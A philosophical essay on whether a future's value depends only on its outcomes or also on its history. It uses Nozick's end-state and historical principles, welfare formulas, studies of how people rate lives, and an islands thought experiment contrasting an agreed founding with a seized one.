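# End-State and Historical Principles for Judging Whether a Future Is Good

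## Nozick's distinction between end-state and historical principles

We can judge a long-term future solely by what it is like, including how many people live in it, how well their lives go, and how they share resources. We can also consider how it came about, so that a peaceful and prosperous world its inhabitants freely chose could be better than an otherwise identical one that somebody forced on them. Robert Nozick introduced the usual terms for this difference, "end-state" and "historical", in political philosophy, where he applied them to the narrower question of whether it is just for people to own what they do.

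Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher and a Harvard colleague of John Rawls, who sent him the proofs of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: The Aftershock* quotes Nozick's recollection that the proofs got him "fired up" and that he decided to write a book of his own. That book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), won a National Book Award in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* summarises its thesis as the claim that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects only life, liberty, property and contract. Nozick drew his distinction between end-state and historical principles while answering the many people who think a state should also correct the distribution of wealth.

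### Three principles of justice in holdings

In *Distributive Justice*, the seventh chapter of the book, Nozick (1974) proposed three principles for judging whether holdings, the things people possess, are just. The principle of justice in acquisition covers how people may come to own unowned things. The principle of justice in transfer covers how holdings may pass from one person to another; it allows gifts and voluntary exchange but excludes fraud. In a wholly just world, these two principles would be enough. A person would be entitled to a holding only by acquiring it under the first principle or receiving it under the second from someone entitled to it, and a distribution would be just if everyone were entitled to what they held. But people also steal, defraud and enslave, so Nozick added a principle for rectifying past injustices, which draws on what people actually did and the best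 estimate of what would have happened without those injustices.

Nozick left the details of all three principles unstated. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, pointed out that people presumably have some rights, such as rights over their own bodies, before they acquire or receive anything, and therefore put a principle of initial rights before the other three.

In Nozick's theory, a distribution is just if it arises from a just one through a series of just steps. He compared this with logic, where valid rules of inference carry truth from premises to conclusion. But a distribution isn't just merely because it could have come about by just steps, whereas a conclusion is true if someone could have deduced it from true premises. A thief's victims could have given him the goods, but they didn't, so he has no right to them. Nozick called justice in holdings historical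 because it depends on what actually happened.

### Structure and history

Nozick contrasted this theory with what he called current time-slice principles. Someone who holds a time-slice principle judges a distribution only by who has what at a single moment, according to some rule about structure. One of his examples is a utilitarian who prefers whichever distribution has the greater sum of utility and breaks ties in favour of the more equal one.

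It follows that any two structurally identical distributions are equally just. Nozick counts two distributions as structurally identical if they have the same profile of shares, even if different people hold those shares. If I have ten and you have five, the distribution is structurally identical to one in which you have ten and I have five. On a time-slice principle, the two are equally just regardless of whether the person with ten earned it or stole it.

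Time-slice principles judge a distribution at a single moment, but a principle could also apply to a series of moments and give someone more now because they had less before. Schmidtz (2006), in *Nozick*, illustrated the difference with two couples, the Smiths and the Joneses, who do the same jobs at the same factory. The Joneses are three years older, started three years earlier and get each seniority rise three years before the Smiths do. An egalitarian who looks at one moment at a time finds inequality in every year that both couples are at work, while one who compares lifetime incomes may find none. Nozick thought that applying a principle over time in this way made no essential difference, and he called all such unhistorical principles, including time-slice ones, "end-result" or "end-state" principles.

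That point matters for judging futures because someone can consider every moment of a future without taking into account how people came to have what they hold. Suppose I have ten units and you have five on Monday, and on Tuesday I have five and you have ten. Tables showing who has what on each day would be the same whether I gave you the five units or you took them at knifepoint. Nozick accepted that past tables reflect some of the information that others think relevant, but said that nobody could recover it from them.

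The term "end-state" can mislead because writers on the long-term future also use it to mean a destination. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes utopianism as working out an ideal end-state for society and aiming towards it. Nozick uses the term for a way of judging. Either kind of principle, historical or end-state, can apply to a society's final condition or to each decade before it.

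Nozick defines historical principles as those holding that people's past actions or circumstances can create different entitlements or deserts. Because this requires only that the past can matter, someone who holds a historical principle may also care a great deal about the structure of a distribution. A pure end-state theorist, however, has to say that the past never matters except through its effect on people's shares.

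Nozick offered two examples to show that most people already consider time-slice principles insufficient. In the first, people imprisoned for murder or war crimes have much less than people outside. To judge whether this is just, we look at what each person has now, but we also ask whether the prisoners did something to deserve a smaller share.

His second example, taken from his political opponents, extends the point to things people want. On one traditional socialist view, workers are entitled to the full product of their labour because they have earned it. A socialist who holds this view would not be comforted to learn that the actual distribution has the same structure as the one he favours, except that the owners of capital have what the workers should have and the workers have the very little that the owners should have. Nozick thought this socialist was right to hold on to ideas such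 as earning and desert, and mistaken only about which kinds of production give rise to which entitlements.

The two examples are good evidence that a bare table of shares leaves something out, but weaker evidence that what it leaves out is always the past. In the socialist's case, different people occupy the high and low places, so a principle that ignored history but considered who does the work now could also tell the two distributions apart. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same limitation. Three people, A, B and C, could have incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or of 4, 22 and 13, or of 20, 8 and 8. A utilitarian about income picks the second set because it has the largest total, 39 against 31 and 36, while an egalitarian picks the first. We then learn that under the second set B has enslaved A and employs C as overseer, while under the third A is entirely free. That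 plainly ought to affect the verdict, but being a slave is a fact about A's present life, so an end-state theorist can reply that the table should have included freedom. The prisoners are a harder case for the end-state theorist, because a murderer in a cell differs from an innocent person in the same cell by something that happened before either was imprisoned.

### Patterned principles

Nozick also distinguished patterned from unpatterned principles, a distinction readers often confuse with the one between end-state and historical principles. A principle is patterned if it makes shares vary with some natural dimension, or with a weighted sum or ranked list of such dimensions. "To each according to moral merit" is patterned because nobody may have a larger share than someone of greater merit. "To each according to need" is also patterned. Nozick required the dimensions to be "natural" because,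 for any set of holdings, one could invent an artificial quantity that varied with it, though he admitted that he had no general test for naturalness.

Nozick's own entitlement theory is unpatterned. Some people are paid what their work adds, others win at gambling, and others live on a partner's income or on interest from loans, so the resulting distribution doesn't follow any single dimension. Nozick credited the economist F. A. Hayek with seeing that much of the distribution will reflect what people do for one another in exchange. But Nozick regarded this as one strand among several, not as a standard that a society has to meet.

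Whether a principle is patterned and whether it is historical are separate matters, and a principle may be either without the other.

| | Patterned | Unpatterned |
|---|---|---|
| **Historical** | Merit: shares rise with what people have done to deserve them | Entitlement: shares are whatever just acquisition, transfer and rectification produce |
| **End-state** | Equality: everyone has the same share | Utility: whichever distribution has the greatest sum |

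Distribution by merit is patterned but not end-state, because merit depends on past conduct. Maximizing utility is an end-state principle, but it is not patterned in the narrow sense, because the greatest total may come from equal shares in one society and very unequal shares in another. Equality is harder to classify as patterned, since equal shares do not vary with anything. It qualifies only if "the same for everyone" counts as the limiting case of a pattern.

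Some principles do not fit neatly into the table. Nozick gives "distribute according to I.Q." as an example of a patterned principle that is not historical. Applying it requires no knowledge of the past, but it does require knowing each person's I.Q., which a plain list of shares does not include. Strictly, then, the principle is neither historical nor purely structural. Nozick also widened his use of "pattern" to cover the designs that end-state principles produce, which puts utility in the patterned column and leaves only entitlement in the other. Schmidtz complained that the two categories had become three or perhaps four by the end of the discussion, and that they are "not so easily kept separate". Vallentyne called the distinctions somewhat confused and not very useful. He took Nozick's real target to be any theory that is not purely procedural, meaning one that does not derive the justice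 of a distribution entirely from a just starting point and just steps.

Vallentyne is right about the target of Nozick's best-known argument, which is patterns in the wide sense. In that argument, fans freely pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain and so upset whatever distribution they started from. Distribution by merit is one of the argument's targets and is also a historical principle, so the argument cannot show that history matters in itself, even if it succeeds. Still, Nozick's book shifted attention away from single moments. In *My Dinner with Nozick*, Schmidtz (2024) credits the Chamberlain story with leading egalitarians to ask how people are treated over time. For judging futures, the distinction to keep is the simpler one between views on which the past can matter in itself and views on which it cannot.

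### Choosing principles without knowing the past

Nozick also used the distinction to criticize Rawls's method. Rawls asked which principles people would agree to in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides who they are and what they have done. In a later part of *Distributive Justice*, Nozick argued that people in that position can agree only on end-state principles as fundamental, whether or not those principles are correct.

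Nozick imagined students who have sat their examinations but don't yet know their marks. They must agree on how to divide up a total equal to the sum of the marks their teacher actually gave. Equal marks would be an obvious choice. If the total depended on how they divided it, they might prefer to make the lowest mark as high as possible. Self-interest gives them no reason to choose the historical principle that each should get the mark an impartial and qualified examiner gave. The reverse of that principle would give the best mark to the student entitled to the worst, and so on down the list. If two students' work earned 90 and 50, and they have no idea whose earned which, each has an even chance of 90 or 50 under either rule, so the fair rule looks no better to them than the absurd one.

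Nozick claimed that if some fundamental historical principle is correct, the procedure will miss it, which does not prove that any historical principle is true. He granted that people might still derive historical rules from end-state principles, much as utilitarians try to derive a ban on punishing the innocent from the ban's good effects. A society that cares only about results can have excellent reasons to forbid theft, but it cannot say that the theft matters apart from its results. The argument also applies to anyone who ranks futures by asking which they would rather be born into, without knowing their place in it. If they care only about how they would fare, they will rank two futures with the same lives in them equally, however different the events that led there.

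### From just holdings to good futures

All of this concerns only a limited kind of justice. Vallentyne thinks Nozick is best read as concerned only with enforceable duties owed to individuals, a subject that covers "but a small part of morality". A whole future includes much that nobody holds as property, such as how many people get to live and whether they are happy. Someone can therefore agree that the thief's goods are unjustly held and still think the world with the theft is exactly as good as one where the victims gave the same goods away. To get from Nozick's conclusion to a claim about how good a future is, one needs a further premise that he did not argue for, namely that such an injustice makes a world worse in itself.

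Four judgments about a future are easy to confuse. A future is good to the extent that what it contains is worth having. It is just if everyone in it has what others owe them. Its institutions are legitimate if those who hold power are entitled to use it. Bringing it about was permissible if the people who did so acted only in ways morality allowed them to.

People's holdings can all be just while their lives go badly, as when a crop disease ruins a community of honest farmers without anyone wronging anyone. An act can also be wrong even though its result is just. Nozick held that a person who punishes an offender without good grounds for believing him guilty acts wrongly, even if the man is guilty and the punishment is the right one. Conversely, an act can be permissible even though it infringes a right. Vallentyne distinguishes infringing a right, which is crossing its boundary without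 authorisation, from violating it, which is doing so without sufficient justification. He finds it implausible that a person's right to refuse is absolute when one hair from their head would provide an antidote for a thousand dying people. Taking the hair would infringe the right but could still be permissible, though the taker might owe an apology or compensation afterwards. Nozick treated rights as very nearly absolute, and left open only whether they might give way to prevent a moral catastrophe.

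Legitimacy is a separate standard. Rawls came to treat it as weaker than justice, allowing for some unjust decisions. Nozick discussed it in an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asked whether a protection agency that had become dominant without violating anyone's rights was thereby entitled to its position. He compared the agency to a restaurant. Customers who choose to eat there entitle it to serve and bill them, but it was never entitled to be the restaurant they chose. Similarly, an agency may be entitled to exercise a power without being entitled to be the one that exercises it.

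History may matter less to a state's legitimacy than Nozick's theory implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gang that seizes a coercive apparatus built up through years of murder and plunder, then suddenly reforms and uses its power only to protect people's rights. Nozick seems committed to denying that this state is legitimate, because of how it arose. The encyclopedia argues that its legitimacy should depend at least primarily on how it behaves now. Someone could accept this and fully condemn the founders without having decided whether the state's origin makes life under it any worse.

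## Four ways of judging a future over time

Suppose we know how well people live in every period of several possible futures and want to rank the futures as wholes. We could look only at how each one ends, add up all the periods, give credit for improvement, or ask how each change came about. Only the last method is historical in Nozick's sense, although the second and third also consider more than how a future ends.

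### Four formulas

Take a future with three periods and the same number of people alive in each. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ stand for how well people live in periods 1, 2 and 3, and V for the value of the whole future.

- The final-condition view: V = v₃. Only the state in which the future settles counts.
- The sum view: V = v₁ + v₂ + v₃. Every period counts equally.
- The order view: V = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + k(v₃ − v₁). The positive number k fixes how much a rise adds and a fall takes away.
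- The historical view: V = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − pn. Here n is the number of changes that somebody imposed by force, and p is the value lost each time.

The third and fourth formulas are each the simplest member of a large family. Other versions could reward a recovery more than a steady climb, or penalise fraud as well as force. A combined version could subtract the penalty for force from the order view's total instead of from the plain sum.

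The table compares four futures. Welfare over three periods is 2, 5 and 9 in F1; 7, 8 and 9 in F2; and 9, 5 and 2 in F3. F4 has the same figures as F1, but somebody imposed the move from 5 to 9 by force. All the other changes happened without force. The figures already include any fear or resentment that the force caused, so people in the last period of F4 live exactly as well as those in the last period of F1. The table uses arbitrary values of ½ for k and 3 for p, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

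| Future | Welfare by period | Final condition | Sum | Order | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2, 5, 9 | 9 | 16 | 19.5 | 16 |
| F2 | 7, 8, 9 | 9 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| F3 | 9, 5, 2 | 2 | 16 | 12.5 | 16 |
| F4 | 2, 5, 9, last change forced | 9 | 16 | 19.5 | 13 |

On the final-condition view, F3 is worst and the other three tie, even though people in F2 live far better before the end. On the sum view, F2 is best and the rest tie, so a future that climbs from 2 to 9 is no better than one that sinks from 9 to 2. The order view separates every pair except F1 and F4. The historical view, as written here, separates every pair except F1 and F3, which have the same total and involve no force. Combining the credit for improvement with the penalty for force would separate all six pairs, with scores of 19.5, 25, 12.5 and 16.5 for F1 to F4.

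### Why three of the four are end-state views

The final-condition view is a time-slice principle applied to the last moment. Nozick counted the sum and order views as end-state views too, even though they cover the whole course of events, including the past, because "nothing is changed", he wrote in *Distributive Justice*, when structural principles operate on a series of moments.

The first three formulas each turn a row of figures into a single number. F1 and F4 have the same row, so any formula of that kind must give them the same value, even if it gives extra weight to the worst period or rewards recoveries after a slump. To distinguish them, we need to know how 5 became 9, and the row doesn't contain that information.

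The order view is not historical in Nozick's sense, because it never lets two futures with the same structure differ in value because of what people did. It does let the past affect what the last period, considered by itself, is worth. A last period at 9 brings a bonus of 3.5 when it follows a first period at 2, but only 1 when it follows a first period at 7. But we are judging whole futures, and as wholes F1 and F2 have different structures.

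The classification matters for arguments about utopian politics, where people often say that the end does not justify the means. They may mean that the suffering along the way also counts, which is a reason to prefer F2 to F1 and is fully accounted for by the sum view. Or they may mean that nobody should force people into a better society, even if the force leaves everyone as well off as they would otherwise have been. Only this second objection could put F4 below F1, and whether it should is a separate question. Many people who refuse to judge a future by its final condition have only the first objection, so they do not hold a historical principle.

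### Judging by the final condition alone

If the first two figures in F1 were −100 and −100, the final condition would still be 9, so on the final-condition view this future would be as good as F2 and better than one that runs 9, 9, 8. That is very hard to believe, because the good lives of later people do not lessen the suffering of those who live in the first two periods.

The view looks more reasonable when the final condition lasts much longer than everything before it. If F1 and F2 each stay at 9 for a thousand periods, their totals are 9,007 and 9,015, a difference of less than 0.1 per cent. Someone who holds the sum view would then have good reason to worry mostly about where a future settles. But the reason would be that most of life takes place in the final condition, and F2 would still be better by 8. Even if both futures went on forever and their totals became infinite, F2 would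 be ahead in two periods and behind in none.

Some futures also have no final condition. If welfare alternates between 2 and 9 for ever, it never settles at either figure. We could use the long-run average, 5.5, but then we would be counting all the periods again. If a civilization goes extinct and we treat the empty world as its final condition, it gets the same score as every other extinct civilization, whether it flourished for a century or a million years. If we use the last inhabited period instead, one terrible final year can outweigh ten thousand good ones.

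### Whether a rising life is better than a falling one

The sum view avoids these problems, but it implies that F1 and F3 are equally good, which many people find hard to accept. The best-known argument against this implication concerns a single life. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, describes one life that begins with deprivation and struggle and ends with success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Even if each moment in one life is matched by an equally good moment in the other, so that their sums are the same, Velleman thinks most people would say the improving life is better.

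Velleman claims only that the judgement is reasonable to entertain, not that it is right. If welfare simply added up, he argues, we could dismiss the judgement without further thought. This is weaker support than it may seem, because people can reasonably entertain a claim that is necessarily false, as mathematicians often do. He also argues that if a life's value were a sum, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value to which the life could fall, yet nobody who has read the opening chapters of a biography thinks its subject has already secured fifteen years' worth of value. A defender of the sum can answer that the fifteen good years are a real gain, but a small one beside the sixty that may follow.

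The philosopher Michael Slote proposed that good things count for more when they come late in life. Velleman doubts that timing alone matters. Suppose a politician can have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. He would care if he learned that the early success would lead to a sudden decline, or that the late success would complete a slow rise.

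How the good times are connected with the bad also matters. The politician's years of toil might end when he wins an election, or when he wins the lottery and retires. Even if he is equally well off afterward, only the election victory rewards his effort. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage might end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or the first marriage might become happy. Velleman thinks the life with one marriage may be better, even though each day is just as good or bad as in the other life, because its unhappy years led to something.

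Velleman goes beyond the order view because the lottery winner and the election winner can have the same amounts of welfare in the same order. He concludes that no calculation from ordered amounts of momentary welfare can give the value of a life. His view has the form of a historical one by Nozick's test, since what a person did earlier can make two structurally identical lives differ in value. He makes a similar comparison himself, with theories on which the justice of a distribution depends on what people deserve for their conduct as well as on the sizes of their shares. But his argument does not depend on force or consent. One could accept all of it and still value F1 and F4 equally, if the forced change was as fitting a sequel to the earlier struggles as the free one.

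Kraut defends the sum in a later chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*. He holds that we should assess a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, and that no period inherently counts for less. He thinks narrative matters only when it affects experience. On his account, a divorced man who regrets his wasted years has a worse life because he feels the regret.

*A new well-being atomism* (2022) develops the other reply. It keeps the claim that a life's value depends solely on the value of its moments, but gives a more general account of what makes a moment go well. An election winner who looks back with pride on years of campaigning has something at that moment that the lottery winner lacks. If that makes the moment better, the two lives were never equal moment by moment. Velleman would object that this can't cover every case, because how well off someone is at a moment depends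 on what is true at that moment. We don't say that a childhood of hardship wasn't so bad after all because the child's hopes came true decades later. The atomist must then find the entire difference between wasted and redeemed years in how the later moments go.

### How people rate lives with different endings

A more sceptical reply is that people favour rising lives because of a quirk in how they judge sequences. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies of how a life's ending affects how desirable that life seems. One of the characters in the studies was Jen, whom Daniel Kahneman later described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. According to LitCharts' guide to the book, Jen never married and had no children. In one version she was extremely happy all her life and then died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, at 30 for some readers and at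 60 for others. In the other version she lived five years longer, to 35 or 65, and those extra years were pleasant but less so than the rest.

Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when moderately bad years followed the worst ones. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet writer who survived the labour camps. The length of a life hardly affected the ratings. According to Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, which summarises Kahneman's account, doubling Jen's life from 30 years to 60 did not change how desirable participants rated it, while adding five mildly pleasant years lowered even their ratings of her total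 happiness.

That last result looks like a plain mistake, since adding happy years to a life can't reduce its total happiness. The ratings don't favour the order view over the sum view either. Suppose each of Jen's first 30 years is worth 9 and each of the extra five is worth 6. The extra years raise the sum from 270 to 300. With k at ½, the order formula subtracts only 1.5 for the decline, so the longer life still scores much higher, at 298.5. The average, however, falls from 9 to about 8.6. Participants seem to have judged something like a typical year and then given extra weight to the last ones.

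The finding most relevant to order is that moderately intense years had less effect in the middle of a life than at its end. But people give endings extra weight even where this is hard to justify. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which participants judged series of discomfort ratings. Participants found an episode rated 2, 5, 8, 4 much less aversive than one rated 2, 5, 8, although it included the same discomfort plus five more minutes of discomfort. The worst and last ratings together explained 94 per cent of the variation in judgements, and duration added only 3 per cent.

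Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, tested whether events after a person's death change how others rate that person's life. They asked 68 students to read 18 short life stories and rate each life from 0 to 100. A researcher who discovers a drug and dies admired scored 86.0 for how good his life was, but 57.9 if people learned after his death that the drug caused birth defects. A political activist who dies in prison scored 24.6, or 46.1 if his country later honoured him as a hero. These shifts can be defended, since the drug did turn out to do more harm than good. But events after a man's death cannot change how happy he was, and ratings of how much happiness the lives contained also moved, from 84.8 to 71.7 for the researcher and from 30.0 to 38.8 for the activist.

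Rozin and Stellar also had another group rate how engaging each story was. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the first group's ratings of how good the life was. This fits Velleman's claim that a better life story need not be a better story to tell. Together, the experiments show that a preference for rising lives is, on its own, poor evidence of what is valuable. They count less against Velleman's examples of effort and reward, because Jen's readers never had to compare an earned success with a windfall.

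### From one life to many generations

Even if a rising life is better for the person who lives it, F1 may be no better than F3. Much depends on how long the periods are. If they are stages in the same people's lives, everyone in F1 has a rising life and Velleman's argument applies to each of them. If they are centuries, nobody in F1 rises from 2 to 9, because the people who live at 2 die before others live at 9. The two futures would probably not contain the same individuals either. Kahane points out in *History and Persons* that minor changes in the past would have altered the whole sequence of later births. Velleman compares two lives that one person might have, and nobody has that choice between rival histories.

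Masny, in *The Shape of History*, sets this complication aside by imagining the same people, with the same levels of welfare, living at different times in an improving history and a declining one. Many people still prefer the improving history, and he asks whether any of the usual explanations for preferring improvement within an individual life can account for this. One is Slote's idea that later goods count for more. Another is the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that an upward pattern is good in itself. In the simple formula used here the two are equivalent, because adding half the rise from the first period to the last is the same as weighting the three periods at ½, 1 and 1½.

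Masny rejects both explanations using two cases. In the first, which he adapts from Johann Frick, people live like mayflies, with each generation laying eggs and dying before the next one hatches, so no generation can affect another. Welfare rises over the centuries if storms and earthquakes become rarer, and falls if they become more common. In the second, culture and institutions remain stable while fruit and vegetables gradually become tastier or blander. Masny finds the improving and declining versions equally good in both cases, but Slote's and Kamm's principles each imply that the improving version is better.

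He also objects that, if an upward pattern is good in itself, we could create something valuable just by making early generations worse off. Under the formula, if we lower the first period of F1 from 2 to 1, those people lose a full unit, but the future loses only half a unit, because the steeper rise makes up the rest. If k were greater than 1, impoverishing the first generation would make the future better overall. This seems to me the most serious problem for the order view applied across generations, because the value credited to the steeper rise benefits no one.

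Velleman's account does better with the mayflies, who neither learn from their ancestors nor complete their work, but it has other problems. A person may redeem a misfortune by learning from it, but Masny argues that what we have learned from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination does not cancel the badness of what the victims suffered. He also notes an objection that a history, unlike a life, has no clear subject for whom its narrative could be good. And some histories seem to lack the relevant narrative. Suppose one society slowly becomes equal because it happens to find resources that mainly benefit the poor, while another starts out equal and loses its equality through neglect. Neither learns from past mistakes or fulfils earlier efforts, yet Masny thinks the first history is better.

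Masny's explanation is that the second society failed to keep something worth keeping. On his account, decline is worse when people neglect or destroy valuable parts of their culture, such as works of art, traditions, languages and relations of equality. These failures are bad in themselves, though successful conservation adds no value in itself. So improvement is usually, but not always, better than decline. Masny applies this to an imaginary resource that could greatly raise living standards but will eventually run out. If the shape of history did not matter, using most of the resource early would be as good as phasing it in gradually, other things being equal. He favours phasing it in, because a society that peaks early is likely to lose much of what it has built.

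The account has two awkward results. Masny accepts that a declining history could be worse overall than an improving one even if everyone in it had more welfare, provided its failures of conservation were bad enough. He also has to say that a civilization ruined purely by bad luck is no worse for having declined. He considers whether isolation and limited resources had always doomed Easter Island's society, but answers that the islanders contributed to the collapse by using so much timber to erect their statues. That answer covers Easter Island, but anyone who thinks unpreventable decline also makes a history worse will need a different theory.

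Masny's account, like Velleman's, goes beyond the order view. He holds that the loss of something valuable counts only if it is suitably connected to what people did or cared about. Two futures with the same sequence, 9, 5, 2, can therefore differ in value if neglect caused the fall in one and drought caused it in the other.

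## Two futures alike in every respect except how they came about

A society that loses its heritage through neglect will usually differ in other ways from one that loses it through drought. The people in the neglectful society may be less curious, or may blame one another afterwards. To find out whether history matters in itself, we need to compare two futures that differ only in their history.

Suppose a group of islands has no common government. In the first future, the "agreed future", delegates from all the islands bargain for three years and produce a constitution, which every adult then accepts. In the second, the "seized future", a few dozen people take control of the ports and power stations after the same three years and impose a constitution that happens to be identical, word for word. Nobody resists or gets hurt, and the new rulers follow their own rules and leave office when their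 terms end. Three centuries later, no records of the founding survive in either future. The islanders live well under good laws and have no idea where the laws came from.

F1 and F4 in the earlier table matched only in their welfare figures, whereas the two island futures match in everything except the route.

### What the two futures must share

The same people must live in both futures, even though a real seizure of power would change who was later born. Each person must also be equally well off in both futures in every period, including the founding years. The generation that lived through the change is easy to overlook when matching the three happy centuries.

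The institutions must work the same way from day to day in both futures, and people must be able to change them in the same ways. If the seizers' descendants could veto amendments, power would be unequal in the present of the seized future, and an end-state theorist could object to that without mentioning the past. The futures' prospects must also match, so that another coup is no more likely in one than in the other.

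Suppose the islanders in both futures believe that their ancestors agreed to the constitution. In the seized future this belief is false, and some philosophers think that living under a deception is bad for people even if they never discover it. To avoid this difference, we should stipulate that the islanders have no beliefs about the founding.

Even then, forgetting may not be neutral. Kahane argues in *The Significance of the Past* that we have reason to know about past events because of the good and evil in them, and he finds it preposterous that our main reason to know about slavery could be the lessons it teaches. On this view, islanders who have forgotten a great wrong may lack something that islanders who have forgotten a vote do not. We can suppose that a fire destroyed the archives, so that nobody is to blame for the forgetting. Any remaining difference is due only to what happened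 at the founding, so it is part of what we are testing.

We can't stipulate that the islanders are equally entitled to what they have in both futures. On Nozick's theory, entitlement depends on history, so that stipulation would rule out his answer in advance.

### The argument that the seized future is worse

The argument has four premises.

1. People who take control of a society without its members' agreement wrong those members, even if they leave them no worse off.
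2. The seized future contains such a wrong and the agreed future does not.
3. Such a wrong makes a future worse in itself, apart from anything it leads to.
4. The seized future is not better in any other way that could make up for the wrong.

It follows that the seized future is worse. The second and fourth premises are true because of how we set up the case. Nozick would accept the first, since he held in *Distributive Justice* that someone can commit an injustice by moving from one distribution to another with the same structure. A utilitarian might also agree that the seizers acted wrongly, because they took a terrible risk with other people's lives, but would reject the third premise, since the risk did no damage in the end.

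The third premise is the one Nozick did not argue for, and most of the disagreement is about it. The obvious evidence for it is that the seized future seems worse when we think about cases like this one, so the argument is circular if we use it to persuade someone who doubts the conclusion. The pair is more useful as a direct test. If the agreed future still seems better after careful thought, its origin must make it better, because the two futures don't differ in any other way.

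Even a clear result would not establish how much a future's origin matters. In the earlier table, a forced change subtracted 3 points, but the islands example could show only that the penalty is greater than zero. Someone could accept the whole argument and still use a future's origin only to break ties.

### Explaining the judgement without history

Real seizures of power kill some people and frighten many more. As Kahane puts it, past suffering is still bad and still affects how good or bad the world is overall. On the sum view, a typical seizure is therefore worse than a typical agreement, even if everyone has forgotten it. Perhaps we prefer the agreed future because we are picturing a typical seizure.

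We can test this by supposing that the seizure frightens the islanders and lowers each islander's welfare by one unit, but that a good harvest that year, which the agreed future lacks, raises it by one unit. Each person's total welfare is then the same in both futures, so anyone who still thinks the seized future is worse must be counting something besides the victims' losses. A critic may object that having no say in one's government is itself a loss of welfare, whatever one feels about it. We can then suppose a harvest good enough to offset that loss too, and ask again whether the seized future is worse.

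Another explanation is that people who take power by force usually rule badly, so a violent origin is a warning sign. But we already know that the islands did well for three centuries, so we no longer need the warning. We may still be suspicious out of habit, which we can check by imagining a world where seizures of power have nearly always led to better government than agreements have. People who disliked seizures only as a sign of bad rule should lose their objection there, so anyone who still objects cares about something else.

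It is harder to answer the doubt about whether we can really imagine the two futures as equal. We can read that the coup frightened nobody and still picture soldiers in the streets, and more stipulations won't help much if we fail to absorb them. A smaller case may help. A woman dies and her will is lost. Her nephew forges another, which by coincidence leaves everyone exactly what the lost one did, and nobody ever finds out. We can easily imagine the family's lives going just as they would have with the real will. The nephew still did wrong, but it is much less obvious that his forgery makes the family's next fifty years, or the world, any worse.

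The islands may be similar. Part of the apparent difference in value may be our condemnation of the seizers, which we extend to the society they founded. Someone who judges the society separately from its founders may still find the seized future slightly worse, and nothing said so far proves them mistaken. But that judgement is much weaker than the one we started with, and little else supports the third premise.

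### Whether a thing's value can depend on its past

The traditional view of value also gives a general reason to doubt that an origin could matter in this way. On that view, a thing's value for its own sake depends only on what the thing itself is like. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, defined a kind of value as intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". It follows that a thing can't gain or lose intrinsic value merely because its circumstances change, and that two things that are exactly alike must have the same degree of intrinsic value.

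Moore used evolution to show what this definition excludes. If "better" meant "favoured in the struggle for existence", it would be an objective matter whether one type of human being was better than another. But it would not be an intrinsic matter, because the type that did better in one environment might do worse in another without changing.

The usual counterexample is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan (1998) used it in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, where he argued that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its relations to other things, and even on its having been useful. In a passage that Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Kagan suggests that the pen now has value as an end because of its history, and that destroying it would make the world less valuable.

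A replica could match the pen down to the last scratch. By Moore's definition, the two pens would have the same intrinsic value. If Kagan is right, the original would also have value for its own sake that the replica lacks, because Lincoln never signed anything with the replica.

Both claims can be true if "intrinsic" and "for its own sake" mean different things. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Korsgaard argued that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. The first is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from elsewhere. The second is between ends, which we value for their own sake, and means, which we value for what they bring. Her example is a mink coat. People who want one may list it beside travel or peace of mind, and won't swap it for a plastic parka that keeps them warmer. Yet nobody would want it if human beings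 didn't feel the cold, and its value also depends on economic and symbolic conditions outside the coat. According to *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a blog post about Tucker's paper, it is now widely accepted that a thing can have one of these two kinds of value without the other.

Tucker thinks the examples fail by their defenders' own standards. On one common account, a thing has value for its own sake only if it doesn't have that value because something else is valuable. But Kagan says the pen is valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was good. So the pen's value derives from the value of emancipation and, on this account, is not value for its own sake. Tucker gives similar arguments against two other accounts and concludes that such objects have sentimental value. He rejects a looser rule that would exclude only value that depends entirely on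 the value of something else, because almost everything would then qualify, since even a knife's usefulness depends partly on its shape.

To apply this to the islands, we have to decide what we are evaluating. Suppose it is the islanders' society three centuries on, considered by itself. The two societies are exactly alike, so Moore would have to give them the same intrinsic value. Kagan's approach allows them to differ in value, but Tucker's objection then applies. If the later society is worse because the seizure was bad, its lower value derives from the badness of something else. A defender could answer that the mere fact that nobody agreed to the constitution lowers the society's value. But it is hard to see why that would matter to a society three hundred years later unless imposing the constitution was bad at the time.

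The difficulty disappears if we evaluate the whole of each future, including its founding. The two wholes are not exactly alike, since only one contains a seizure, so Moore's principle allows them to differ in value. Tucker also allows an exception for complex things that are good because their parts are. Someone can therefore accept Moore's view and still hold the third premise, provided they count the seizure itself as bad and don't count the later centuries as worse because of it.

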